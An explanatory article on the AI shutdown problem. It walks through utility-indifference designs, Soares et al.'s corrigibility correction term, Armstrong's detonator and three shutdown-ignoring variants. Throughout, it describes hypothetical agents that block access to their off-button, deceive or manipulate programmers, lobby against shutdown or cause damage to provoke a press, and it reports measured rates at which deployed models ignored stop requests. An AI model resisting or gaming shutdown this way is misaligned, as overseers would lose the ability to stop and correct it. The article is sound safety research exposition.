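# Agents That Plan as if Their Shutdown Button Did Not Exist

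## The shutdown problem and the proposal to leave the button out of the plan

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an artificial agent that stops when people tell it to, does not interfere with their decision about whether to tell it, and otherwise does its work competently. Researchers in AI safety and decision theory study it mostly through small invented cases with an agent, a task and a shutdown button. Pressing the button stands for sending any signal that tells the agent to stop, whether by typing an instruction or flipping a physical switch. One family of proposed solutions has the agent choose its actions as though no one could ever press the button.

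### Why a goal gives a reason to stay on

The agents in these cases maximise expected utility. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, and the agent takes the action with the highest average number, weighting each outcome by its probability given that action. "Wants" and "prefers" are shorthand for how the agent ranks its options by these numbers.

Suppose a robot's utility is 1 if it delivers a cup of coffee and 0 if it does not. It puts the chance that somebody switches it off on the way at one in ten, and otherwise it is sure to succeed. Its expected utility is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch first, so it disables the switch, even though its utility function doesn't mention survival. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same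 argument applies if the robot's goal is to make paperclips or produce mathematical proofs. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who developed the argument, concluded that agents with very different final goals will tend to share some intermediate ones. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, list self-preservation, self-improvement and the acquisition of resources among these.

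The argument applies only to agents that can foresee a shutdown and do something about it. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, can neither foresee being turned off nor prevent it, so Thornley counts it as safe in this respect whatever its goals. A shutdown routine in the code is not enough for a more capable agent. Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains that an agent built to make paperclips has a reason to delete the routine if it can edit its own program and correctly predicts that the routine would reduce its output.

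Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that extending this argument to the agents people will actually build takes more premises than its defenders usually supply. An agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, and staying on can serve one of them without serving the whole set. A request to stop is also information, because someone who urgently asks for a halt has probably seen something going wrong. An agent that cares about human welfare should then expect worse results from carrying on.

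Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had already considered a design that relies on this kind of concern for people. The agent is uncertain about the details of its goal of maximising the internal satisfaction of all humans, and its programmers count on being able to tell it when they are dissatisfied. It investigates whether opiates or stimulants give people more satisfaction, and resists any attempt to turn it off and stop it drugging people. Concern for people protects the off-switch only if the designers specified that concern correctly, but they need the off-switch most when they specified it wrongly. Thorstad's objection still has force against predictions, because the coffee argument shows what an agent with a certain kind of goal would do but leaves open how common such agents will be.

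Deployed models already show some resistance. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of computer work and gave seven current models a way to check who had sent each request. The models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 percent of cases, depending on the set of tasks, and the worst result for one model on one set was 11.7 percent. In 12 to 26 percent of those failures, again depending on the set, the model's stated reason was that the task came first, which sounds like the coffee robot. These figures bear only loosely on the theory, because language models have no explicit utility function and a stated reason is weak evidence of what produced the behaviour.

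### A model in three steps

Soares and colleagues called the wider aim corrigibility and defined it informally in four parts. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the breakage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems, so any agent it creates must be corrigible too.

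The definition was too loose for proofs, so they reduced it to a case small enough to calculate. Everything happens in three steps:

- The agent takes a first action, a₁.
- The programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation, o, that tells it which.
- The agent takes a second action, a₂, which may be to shut down.

The probability the agent assigns to each observation depends on its first action, so the agent can influence whether the button is pressed. Hiding a fault at the first step makes a press less likely, and causing alarm makes one more likely. The programmers must write a utility function U(a₁, o, a₂) that covers the whole sequence. For every combination of first action and observation, the agent will pick the second action that maximises U. Anticipating this, it picks the first action with the highest expected U. Any tampering with the button therefore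 happens at the first step, before the agent knows whether the button will be pressed.

The programmers start with two utility functions. The normal utility, U_N, is their first attempt to write down what they want done. It may be flawed, since they would have little need for a button if it were perfect. The shutdown utility, U_S, rewards stopping safely. Soares and colleagues admit that assuming a ready-made U_S is unrealistic. For example, an agent halfway through putting up a building might endanger people if it let go of its machinery's controls at once, but it might stay active for days if it had to take everything down first.

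They then set out five requirements for the combined function U:

1. U must give the agent an incentive to shut down if the programmers press the button.
2. U must not give it an incentive to prevent a press.
3. U must not give it an incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
4. U must give it an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
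5. Otherwise, the agent should maximise U_N.

This list has no separate item for repairing a broken button, the third part of the informal definition. Researchers still use the five items as a checklist. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which presents a method for rewriting any goal so that an agent accepts shutdown, claims that its method satisfies the first three and the fifth, and adds an extension for the fourth.

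### Why joining the two utilities fails

The obvious construction sets U equal to U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. This meets requirement 1, because only U_S counts after a press. It also removes the reason to delete the shutdown routine, since an agent maximising the joint function does better if its later self follows U_S after a press. However, if one function offers higher values than the other, the agent can have a reason to cause or prevent a press.

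Suppose that U_S pays a fixed reward for shutting down and less for anything else. The agent's ordinary work is worth 100 by U_N if nobody interrupts it, and the chance of a press is 50 percent if the agent leaves the button alone. For a cost of 10 in lost work it can cut that chance to 10 percent, perhaps by misleading the programmers. For the same cost it can raise the chance to 90 percent. The expected scores depend on the size of the shutdown reward:

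| Shutdown reward | Leave the button alone | Prevent a press | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75 | **86** | 54 |
| 100 | **100** | 91 | 99 |
| 150 | 125 | 96 | **144** |

With a reward of 50, shutdown leaves the agent worse off, so it accepts a loss to avoid being shut down. With a reward of 150, it accepts a loss to be shut down. Soares and colleagues prove general versions of both results. Theorem 1 shows that for any action that sacrifices some U_N to make a press less likely, there is a level of shutdown reward below which the agent chooses that action over the harmless default. Theorem 2 shows that for any action that sacrifices some U_N to make a press more likely, there is a level above which the agent chooses it. The second failure is also dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might do deliberate harm to get the programmers to press it.

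In the example, the two thresholds are 77.5 and 102.5, and any reward between them keeps the agent from interfering with the button. The range is this wide only because interfering takes 10 units of work. If it took 1 unit, the range would shrink to between 97.75 and 100.25. As the work required approaches zero, the range narrows to exactly 100, the amount the agent could have earned by continuing to work.

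Setting the reward to 100 would fix this if the agent's prospects stayed the same. But suppose luck raises the value of its ordinary work to 200 while the shutdown reward remains at 100. Preventing a press now scores 181, against 150 for leaving the button alone. If a setback instead cuts the value of the work to 20, causing a press scores 91, against 60 for leaving the button alone. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, describes the same problem. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where three of the four people who wrote *Corrigibility* worked. It explains that rescaling the two functions to match works only for a moment, because the agent's options then change.

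The programmers could also subtract points for deception, for blocking access to the button and for building machines without buttons. Soares and colleagues reject this because the agent keeps its motive despite the penalty and looks for a method that the programmers' definition of deception doesn't cover. Thornley has a similar worry about training an agent to dislike tampering. A trainer can punish the agent for blocking a door, but it could also use threats, misleading arguments, decoy buttons or copies of itself that ignore the signal. Nobody knows how to confirm that an aversion learned on some of these methods extends to the rest.

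The difficulty does not depend on the details of expected utility either. Thornley proves more general theorems about agents that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. The first covers agents that meet six conditions, such as having transitive preferences and being indifferent to whether they themselves tried to tamper with the button. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to get without one, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to get after one.

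A useful agent will usually have such preferences. Thornley gives the example of an agent that discovers facts and ranks runs of the same length by how many facts they yield, from none to five. There are then six possible short runs and six possible long ones, which make 36 pairs of one short run and one long run. If the agent's preferences are complete and consistent, it can lack a preference in at most six of those pairs. Patience makes the problem worse, because an agent that would rather find 101 facts at the next step than 50 now will also, on Thornley's assumptions, give up the 50 to avert a shutdown and collect the 101.

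Thorstad disputes the condition about tampering because an agent that respects people would not be indifferent between a history in which it honours a request to stop and one in which it evades the request. He is right that such an agent escapes the first theorem. But to build one, designers would have to give it a suitable respect for human wishes, and the button was supposed to make success at that less critical.

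### Taking the press out of the calculation

Every case of interference above arises because the agent, at the first step, compares a future with a press to a future without one, finds one of them better, and gives something up to make it more likely. Adjusting the rewards is meant to make the two futures equally good for the agent. The alternative is to remove the comparison by having the agent evaluate its first action as though no press will follow, whatever it does.

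An agent that chooses this way before any press is a shutdown-ignoring agent. In the example above, it scores leaving the button alone at 100 and either kind of interference at 90, whether the shutdown reward is 50 or 150. Interference loses even if it lowers the score only slightly, because it has no benefit in the agent's plan. The second step is unchanged, so if somebody presses the button, the agent observes the press, chooses its second action by U_S and stops.

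Everitt and colleagues classify such designs as "ignorance", because the agents behave as if shutdown were certain not to happen. They distinguish them from designs that adjust the reward until the agent is indifferent to whether the button is pressed, and from designs in which the agent is unsure of its goal and treats a shutdown as evidence about it. Ignorance and indifference differ less than this classification suggests. While working on indifference, Soares and colleagues added a correction term to the agent's score after a press, which produced an agent that ignored shutdown. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that other proposed fixes also turned out to be equivalent to an agent that believes nobody can ever press the button.

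The proposal is appealing partly because it does not reduce ordinary performance. Until the button is pressed, the agent works exactly as a U_N maximiser would if it expected to be left running, which satisfies requirement 5. Other proposals sacrifice some performance. Thorstad criticises one that trains agents to be neutral about how long they run, because such agents pass up gains from running longer. A shutdown-ignoring agent is not neutral in this way and plans for the long run by default.

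The other attraction is that designers do not need a list of forbidden tricks to keep the agent from fighting over the button. An agent that sees no gain in preventing a press has no reason to search for decoys, threats or loopholes in the definition of deception. If this worked as intended, it would meet requirements 2 and 3 by removing the motive to interfere, whereas a penalty leaves the motive in place and has to outweigh it. Two standing complaints, both of which appear in the review of earlier proposals in *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), are that such an agent has no reason to keep the button working and does not prepare for being told to stop.

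## Acting as if shutdown were impossible without believing it

A designer who wants an agent to leave shutdown out of its plans could make it falsely certain that nobody will ever press the button, or that the button is disconnected, and let it otherwise reason normally. Alternatively, the agent could know that people may stop it, and perhaps even when, but have a utility function that makes it choose as though they could not. This is called effective disbelief. Before the button is pressed, the two agents may behave identically, at least until they find evidence about the button.

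### Why a false belief does not last

A capable agent will find plenty of evidence that the button works. It can read its own documentation, inspect its code and watch people switch off other machines. Suppose its designers set its probability that the button works at one in a million. Six independent observations, each ten times as likely if the button works as if it doesn't, bring the odds to about even. Three more bring them to a thousand to one in favour, and the agent again has the coffee robot's reason to prevent its own shutdown.

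The designers could set the probability of shutdown to exactly zero, since under the ordinary rules of probability no evidence can raise it from there. *JFK was not assassinated*, a short post on impossible beliefs, describes an agent that assigns zero probability to President Kennedy's assassination. Put in charge of his security in Dallas, it sends the bodyguards home. After the shooting, it concludes that the films are fake, the witnesses are deluded and the body is a double's. But the supposed conspiracy never makes a mistake, so the agent starts to expect that the next piece of evidence will also point to an assassination. If it investigates thoroughly enough, it may settle on a single undetectable miracle as the explanation, and by then its predictions hardly differ from anyone else's. The zero has lost its effect "not in theory but in practice", which the post presents as an objection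 to any plan to control an agent forever with a false belief.

The same could happen with a belief about a shutdown button. An agent might be certain that its button is disconnected, but see every similar machine halt when someone presses that machine's button. It may then come to expect that some other cause will halt it when someone presses its own. It would have a reason to keep people away from the button while still holding its false belief.

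Editing the agent's utilities can produce the same behaviour without the false belief. *Utility vs Probability* shows this for an event X that the agent cannot affect. The agent's advantage from choosing one action over another is

P(X) × (advantage if X happens) + P(not X) × (advantage if X does not happen).

Making the agent think X twice as likely relative to its alternative would double the weight of the worlds where X happens relative to those where it doesn't. Doubling every utility in the worlds where X happens has the same effect but leaves the agent's probabilities unchanged. Multiplying those utilities by zero removes those worlds from the agent's calculation, as though it gave X no chance. Evidence about X can't undo this because the agent's estimate of X was already correct.

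The same distinction comes up for "Oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. *An Oracle standard trick* describes an Oracle that would act as if a nuclear bomb were about to go off before the person reading its answer could talk to anyone else. A commenter asked whether repeated use might lead such an Oracle to conclude that people read the messages of an identical Oracle elsewhere. The reply was that the Oracle "does not have inaccurate beliefs". It does not expect a bomb, and its utilities alone make worlds without one irrelevant to its choice.

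### Armstrong's detonator

Stuart Armstrong, who later co-wrote *Corrigibility*, set out the idea in a 2010 report, *Utility indifference*. He imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint that it is turning against humanity. The threat does little to restrain a very intelligent AI, which will take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before it defects. But if the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully, it would most likely leave the explosives alone even if it decided to defect, because a plan with fewer steps has fewer ways to fail.

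Setting the two values equal by hand would require knowing how much the AI values defection. Armstrong remarks that anyone who knew that would want to set it to zero or minus infinity immediately. His method therefore adjusts the utilities by a formula that works even if nobody understands the utilities. It uses a random event, such as a quantum measurement, with two outcomes, 1 and 0. Outcome 1 is very likely to set off the explosives.

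Take all the possible worlds that share one history up to the measurement. Let U(E₁) be the average of the AI's original utility u over those with outcome 1, and U(E₀) the average over those with outcome 0. The formula leaves the worlds with outcome 0 as they are. In the worlds with outcome 1 it replaces u by

v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

If the worlds without an explosion average 80 and those with one average 5, every world with an explosion gains 75 points. A world worth 7 is now worth 82, one worth 3 is now worth 78, and their average rises to 80. The AI still ranks these worlds in the same order, but neither outcome of the measurement is better for it on average. Armstrong proves that its decisions before the measurement do not depend on the probability of outcome 1.

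Someone still has to sort the possible worlds by their shared histories. Armstrong expected the AI to be much better at this than people, but thought leaving it to the AI could be dangerous.

### The correction term

Soares and colleagues put a later variation of the technique into their three-step model. The utility function is still U_N if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it is U_S plus a correction term f(a₁), which depends only on the agent's first action. They choose the correction so that, for every first action, the agent expects the same score from both cases:

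E[U_N | no press; a₁] = E[U_S + f(a₁) | press; a₁]

Here E[U_N | no press; a₁] is the normal utility that the agent expects if it takes action a₁ and nobody then presses the button. The agent has already taken its first action when the programmers decide, so f(a₁) is a fixed number at that point and can move outside the average. This gives

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The first part is a bonus that makes up for the normal utility the agent loses when somebody stops it, so the agent has no reason to prevent a press. The second part is a penalty equal to the score the agent expects from shutting down, so it has no reason to cause one. In the earlier example, where uninterrupted work was worth 100, the correction is +50 if the shutdown reward is 50 and −50 if the reward is 150. If luck raises the value of the work to 200, the correction also rises by 100, so the programmers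 no longer have to guess the right reward in advance. An agent that acts many times needs a separate bonus and penalty for every partial history.

After a press, the correction f adds the same number to the score of every second action, so it cannot change which one is best. One can therefore work out the second action from U_S alone and then calculate f. This avoids the apparent circularity in the definition, in which f depends on the expected scores, the scores depend on the second action, and the second action depends on U, which contains f.

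To see what the agent does at the first step, write p for the probability of a press after action a₁, N for E[U_N | no press; a₁] and S for E[U_S | press; a₁]. The correction is then N − S, and the agent's total expected utility is

(1 − p) × N + p × (S + N − S).

The two S terms cancel, which leaves (1 − p) × N + p × N = N. The total is the normal utility expected given no press, whatever the values of p and S.

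Three theorems in *Corrigibility* follow from this:

- **Theorem 3.** An agent that observes a press chooses its second action just as an agent maximising U_S would.
- **Theorem 4.** If one first action has a higher expected U_N given no press than another, the agent prefers it.
- **Theorem 5.** The agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it believed that nobody will press the button. If nobody does press it, the agent also chooses its second action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would.

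Theorem 4 shows that the agent will not give up any normal utility to make a button press more or less likely. Theorem 6 shows, less welcomely, that it will not give up any to keep its shutdown behaviour intact either.

The believer in Theorem 5 is a second, imaginary agent used for comparison. The corrected agent can have an accurate p, and it needs accurate expectations about both cases to calculate f. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, cautions against describing such an agent, even informally, as believing the button will never be pressed. He built a simulated agent with a similar correction, and its calculations include an exact prediction of when the button will be pressed. In some corner cases that prediction affects what the agent does.

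### The blocked door

Suppose an agent can either leave its shutdown button alone or block the door to the room where the button is. If it leaves the button alone, there is a 40 percent chance that somebody will press it, and the agent's work is worth 10 if nobody does. If it blocks the door, nobody can reach the button, but the small effort this takes lowers the value of the work to 9.9. Shutting down is worth 0.

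| First action | Chance of a press | Work if nobody presses | Score without correction | Score with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40% | 10 | 6 | **10** |
| Block the door | 0% | 9.9 | **9.9** | 9.9 |

Without the correction, doing nothing scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 and blocking the door scores 9.9, so the agent blocks the door. With the correction, the agent receives 10 − 0 = 10 extra points if somebody presses the button after it has done nothing, which raises the score for doing nothing to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0 + 10) = 10. Blocking the door prevents any press, and therefore any correction, so it still scores 9.9 and the agent now leaves the door alone.

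If somebody presses the button, the bonus gives the agent no reason to keep working. Suppose U_S gives −5 for continuing to work after a press. With the 10 extra points, continuing scores 5 and shutting down scores 10, so the agent shuts down.

The result depends on how blocking the door affects the work. If the closed door also kept out a draught that slowed the work, and blocking it were worth 10.1, the corrected agent would block it. Holtman tested such a case in a simulated car factory, where the agent could press or disable its own stop button at one step. The agent left the button alone when interfering cut that step's output by 1 percent, was indifferent when output stayed the same, and interfered when output rose by 1 percent. His remedy is to build the agent and the button so that interfering always uses substantial resources.

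The compensation can also fail if it is calculated from the wrong point. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version in which an AI that shuts down receives the reward it expected from the moment it reached the place where people could stop it. Such an AI can still have a reason to avoid that place, or to turn itself into an agent without a shutdown button. In the paper's example, the AI accepts shutdown because the detour would slightly reduce its reward. The paper suggests instead giving the AI the reward it would expect if it avoided shutdown.

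The correction term is also undefined when a button press is certain. To calculate it, the agent needs the average normal utility over the cases in which nobody presses the button, and then there are no such cases. Armstrong had already warned in 2010 that his formula could divide zero by zero. That was one of his reasons for preferring a quantum measurement, where both outcomes keep a fixed chance of occurring.

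Holtman's simulation ran into the problem because his agent predicts its world perfectly. The agent runs a factory that earns 2 points for each petrol car until the public presses a button to stop petrol production, and loses 2 for each one after that. Electric cars always earn 1 point. The public will press the button at the end of the sixth step, unless the agent gives up a tenth of its output to lobby for a delay. Holtman gave the agent the 2015 correction, with a zero wherever the formula was undefined, and the agent lobbied for a delay.

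He then replaced the formula with one that starts at the moment of the press. It compares what the agent would earn from then on under its normal rewards with what it would earn under its shutdown rewards, and both amounts exist even if the press was certain. With this correction, the agent built petrol cars for six steps, switched to electric ones and never lobbied, no matter how effective lobbying would have been.

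### Paying the same whatever the agent does

A simpler reward can make an agent act as if some events were impossible. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) introduces it with a bet on a coin. An agent that is convinced the coin will land tails will bet against heads at any odds. So will an agent that thinks the coin is fair but gets the same fixed reward on heads whatever it bets, because it can't lose by betting.

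Their Theorem 13 generalises this. Suppose an agent's reward R is changed so that it gets a constant c if an event Z happens and R if it does not. An agent with accurate beliefs that maximises the changed reward behaves just like an R-maximiser that treats Z as impossible. Everitt and colleagues note that ignoring an event and being indifferent to it are equivalent in a certain sense, and this theorem gives one such sense.

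The proof compares how the two agents score a policy, meaning a complete plan for what to do in every situation. The agent that treats Z as impossible discards every history in which Z happens, rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1, and takes the average reward. Call the result V. The agent with accurate beliefs gets c if Z happens and averages V if it does not, so its score is

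P(Z) × c + P(not Z) × V.

If P(Z) is the same for every policy, the first part is a constant and the second is V times a positive constant, so the policy with the highest V also has the highest total. For example, suppose Z has a probability of 0.3, c is 50, and two policies have V of 10 and 9.9. Their totals are 22 and 21.93, and changing c would not change the 0.07 difference. Even if Z were almost certain, the agent would plan for the small remaining chance that Z does not happen.

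The proof fails if the agent can change P(Z). Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require Z to be unriggable, meaning that at every point in the agent's history, the probability of Z must be the same whatever policy the agent follows from there.

Their own example meets this condition. A robot at a concert is supposed to give wristbands to guests old enough to drink, and it later earns a point for every drink it serves to a wearer. Half the guests are adults, and the robot judges age correctly two times in three. Humans check one guest in a hundred at random, correct any mistake and penalise the robot for it. A robot that maximises its total reward gives everybody a wristband, because this earns an expected 0.99 points per guest, against about 0.50 for giving wristbands only to guests who look old enough.

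Armstrong and O'Rourke then set the robot's reward to zero for every guest the humans do not check. The robot still knows that checks are rare, but only the checked guests can affect its score. It now gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults. The method works here because the robot cannot influence which guests the humans check.

An agent usually influences whether people press its shutdown button, since even good work makes them less likely to want it stopped. A constant score after a press therefore works like the fixed shutdown reward of the first section, giving the agent a reason to prevent the press if the constant is too low and to cause it if the constant is too high. In the door example, the agent blocks the door if the constant is below 9.75. A constant also gives the agent no reason to obey, because all its options for the second action score the same once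 somebody has pressed the button.

The correction term deals with both problems. It keeps U_S, so the agent still prefers shutting down after a press, and it recalculates the compensating utility for each first action. *Utility vs Probability* explains why a constant is not enough. The right amount depends on the AI's own probability estimates, so nobody can set it from outside. It also has to rebalance the two cases after anything that might happen beforehand. For instance, an AI may be indifferent between heads and tails on a coin flip until somebody it dislikes bets on heads.

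The correction stops the agent from sacrificing anything to change the total chance of a press, but the agent can still influence which situations lead to one, so it can still do what researchers call managing the news. Thorstad describes a similar mistake in an argument against paying taxes. In that argument, either you will go to jail for non-payment or you won't, and in each case you would be better off with the money, so you shouldn't pay. The mistake is to treat jail as settled in advance, although paying is what keeps you out of it. Thorstad makes the comparison to criticise agents trained to be neutral about how long they run, but it applies to any agent that plans around an event as though its own conduct could not affect it.

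People want to be able to stop an agent because of what it does, so the chance that they press the button has to depend on its behaviour. Designers therefore cannot avoid the difficulty by choosing a button that the agent has no influence over. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that a riggable event, one whose probability the agent can influence, is a better starting point if people are to have actual control over the agent.

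Putting Armstrong's quantum measurement between the detonator and the explosives could keep the human decision while still providing an event the AI cannot rig. The AI might influence whether the person presses the detonator, but not the result of the measurement. With the 2010 correction, it would plan as though the person could press the detonator but the explosives would then fail to go off.

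## Three ways to leave the button out, and how they differ

An agent can plan as if nobody will press the button, or as if somebody may press it but nothing will happen. The first assumption can mean two things. The agent can treat an unpressed button as evidence about everything that might have led to a press, just as a silent smoke alarm is evidence that there is no fire. Or it can treat the button as disconnected from those causes, just as cutting the alarm's wire silences it without changing the chance of a fire.

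The three versions of the shutdown-ignoring agent behave alike in simple cases but differ if the agent can influence when people press the button.

### The three formulas

Each version scores the first action, a₁, of the three-step model. After a real press, all three choose the second action using U_S and shut down.

The **conditioning version** uses the normal utility that the agent expects given that nobody presses the button:

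E[U_N | no press; a₁]

A conditioning agent discards the cases in which the button is pressed and averages over the rest. The agent with the correction term is a conditioning agent, since its total score equals this average.

The **intervention version** uses the normal utility that the agent expects if something holds the button signal at "not pressed":

E[U_N | do(no press); a₁]

The "do" notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. Carey and Everitt define it for models in which a function calculates each variable's value from its direct causes and an independent random term. An intervention replaces one variable's function with a constant, which here fixes the signal at "not pressed". The agent then recalculates everything that depends on the signal, but the events that would cause a press stay as likely as before.

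The **dead-button version** keeps the cases with a press but assumes that the agent carries on working in them:

E[max_b U_N(a₁, O, b); a₁]

Here O is whatever the agent will observe, including any press, and b ranges over the possible second actions. The agent gives every observation its true probability and values each one by the highest normal utility it could still get, even though it will actually shut down after a press.

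A commenter named Karl proposed this version in 2014, in an online discussion of the paper by Soares and colleagues. He wrote it as a utility function for the whole sequence. His comment swaps the two cases by mistake, but the intended function is:

- U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody presses the button
- U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁, o) − g(a₁, o) if somebody does

The term f(a₁, o) is the most U_N the agent could still get after observing o, and g(a₁, o) is the most U_S it could get. Neither depends on the second action, so after a press the agent maximises U_S, which gets it g. The two g terms cancel, leaving a total of f, which is what it would have got by carrying on in that same situation. The 2015 correction instead gives the agent the average over the cases without a press. An agent that has just had bad luck can therefore gain from a press under the 2015 correction but not under Karl's.

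### The coin and the arm

An example from Soares and colleagues shows the difference. The agent will observe a coin toss and whether its button has been pressed. Under U_N, heads is worth 10 and tails is worth 0, whatever the agent does afterwards. The agent can either just watch the coin or first build an arm that will press the button if the coin lands tails. Assume nobody else will press it.

If the agent only watches, every version gives a score of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

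If the agent builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The conditioning version discards the tails case because the button is pressed in it. This leaves heads with probability 1, so the arm scores 10.

In the intervention version, the arm still swings on tails, but the signal stays at "not pressed". The coin doesn't depend on the button, so it still lands tails half the time and the arm scores 5. In the dead-button version, the arm does press the button on tails, but the agent assumes it will carry on in a world where the coin landed tails, which is worth 0. The arm again scores 5.

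| Version | Watch the coin | Build the arm for free | Build the arm at a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 5 | **10** | **9** |
| Intervention | **5** | **5** | 4 |
| Dead-button | **5** | **5** | 4 |

The conditioning agent will build the arm if it costs less than 5. The other two are indifferent to building it if it is free, and won't build it if it costs anything.

Descriptions of utility indifference sometimes conflate the first two versions. Carey and Everitt's algorithm for it uses the conditional expectation, so an agent that followed it would build the arm. Their diagram, however, fits the intervention version, because it shows an agent that imagines its first action has no influence on the person's request.

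### Managing the news

The arm removes the tails case from the agent's calculation without making heads any more likely. This is managing the news, and the agent will do it whenever it can tie a button press to an outcome it dislikes.

The conditioning version can favor a plan whose good outcome is extremely unlikely. Suppose the agent can take a guaranteed 9 or buy a lottery ticket that pays 10 with a probability of one in a thousand and nothing otherwise. If it buys the ticket and builds an arm that presses the button when the ticket loses, the conditioning version scores this plan at 10, so the agent gives up the guaranteed 9 and is shut down 999 times in a thousand. Arbital makes the same point about a related formula and calls the button an "outcome pump". In its example, an agent that expects an asteroid to hit the Earth commits to pressing the button if the asteroid hits, as though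 this would keep the asteroid away.

The agent also has a reason to prevent presses that follow good news. If somebody else has built an arm that presses the button on heads, the conditioning version scores leaving the arm in place at 0 and removing it at 5. Soares and colleagues point out that this is dangerous when U_N is flawed, because people may want to stop the agent just when things are going very well according to U_N. If the agent foresees this, it has an incentive to change the people so that they no longer react that way. Theorem 4 still holds, since the agent gives up no normal utility as the formula measures it, but the agent can raise that measure by choosing which cases end in a press.

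If its supervisors are attentive, the conditioning version can prefer a risky method without building anything. Suppose a safe method is worth 10, while a risky one is worth 30 if it works and −20 if it fails. The risky method works 40 percent of the time, so its average value is 0. People press the button only after a failure, too late to prevent the damage. If they catch every failure, the conditioning version scores the risky method at 30. If they catch nine in ten, the score is about 23.5. If they catch only half, it is about 8.6, below the safe method's 10. Over this range, better supervision makes the agent more reckless, because the failures that supervisors catch drop out of its calculation. The intervention and dead-button versions both score the risky method at 0, regardless of supervision.

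An agent that cannot reach its button may do something worse. Soares and colleagues warn that it could commit itself in advance to destructive acts whenever things go badly, so that people press the button. In the coin example, suppose the agent sets up a machine that will do damage if the coin lands tails, lowering the value of that outcome from 0 to −100, and that people respond to the damage by pressing the button 99 percent of the time. The cases without a press are then heads, with a probability of 0.5, and tails with nobody responding, with a probability of 0.005. The conditioning score is

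(0.5 × 10 + 0.005 × (−100)) / 0.505 ≈ 8.9,

which beats the 5 for watching. The agent's own utility function counts the damage as terrible, but 99 percent of the time it occurs in cases that the formula discards. If people were certain to respond, no amount of damage would put the agent off. The other two versions count the damage in full and score the plan at −45.

The agent has to commit before the toss. Once the coin has landed tails, an agent that recalculates its score has no heads case left to favour, and damage can only make the remaining unpressed cases worse. Setting up a machine that runs by itself, or changing its own program, would let the agent keep the commitment.

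Soares and colleagues compare this behaviour to evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence for, including things the action doesn't cause. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory in 1981 for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem but leave the details to later work. The intervention and dead-button versions are two ways to supply those details.

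### Cutting the links into the button or out of it

In a causal diagram, arrows run into the button signal from whatever makes people press the button, and out of it to whatever a press causes. The intervention version removes the incoming arrows. The dead-button version keeps those and removes the arrow from the signal to the agent's own stopping. The coin example doesn't distinguish the two versions because a press there only stops the agent.

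The blocked door example can show the difference. If the agent leaves the door alone, there is a 40 percent chance of a press and the work is worth 10. If the agent blocks the door, there is no press and the work is worth 9.9. Now suppose the button signal also sets off a siren that sends the human staff home, which would lower the value of the work to 5 even if the agent carried on.

The intervention version holds the signal at "not pressed", so the siren stays silent. Leaving the door alone scores 10 and blocking it scores 9.9, so the agent leaves it alone. In the dead-button version, the agent ignores its own shutdown but still expects a press to sound the siren. Leaving the door alone then scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, so the agent blocks the door. It does this to avoid the siren and has no incentive to avoid shutdown itself. To remove the incentive to block the door, the designer would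 have to cut every effect of a press that U_N depends on.

The intervention version can do worse than the dead-button version when it is offered a bet. Say people are almost certain to press the button, and the agent can pay 1 now to get 2 back if the signal reads "not pressed". The intervention version assumes the signal always reads "not pressed", so it expects to gain 1 and accepts. It will almost certainly lose its money. The dead-button version expects the press and declines, but it would accept a similar bet that it will still be running tomorrow, because it leaves out only its own shutdown.

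### A button that might fail by pure chance

A designer could build the intervention version by editing the agent's causal model, if the model has a clearly marked variable for the button. Armstrong described a way to get a similar effect from an agent with an accurate model, by using hardware that has a very small chance of failing.

He imagined a signal that travels down a wire through a noisy gas. The signal almost always arrives, but there is a tiny chance that the random motion of the molecules replaces it with a random signal. An AI gets the same utility in every world where this accident does not happen, so its choices affect its utility only in worlds where it does. This is the constant reward of the last section, which works only for unriggable events. Unlike a button press, a chance accident in a gas can be unriggable, as long as the AI has no way to cause the accident or make it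 more likely.

In Armstrong's example, the signal is a code of 100 binary digits that switches on a second AI, and people send the correct code. The first AI counts only the worlds in which the wire delivers 100 random digits, which match the code with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. It therefore plans as if the second AI will stay off, although it fully expects the second AI to switch on.

When the correct code arrives, the only worlds that still count are those in which the accident happened to write the same code. The AI then adapts to a world where the second AI is running. It knew beforehand that it would almost certainly have to change its plans, but preparing for this would have helped in only one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the worlds that counted then.

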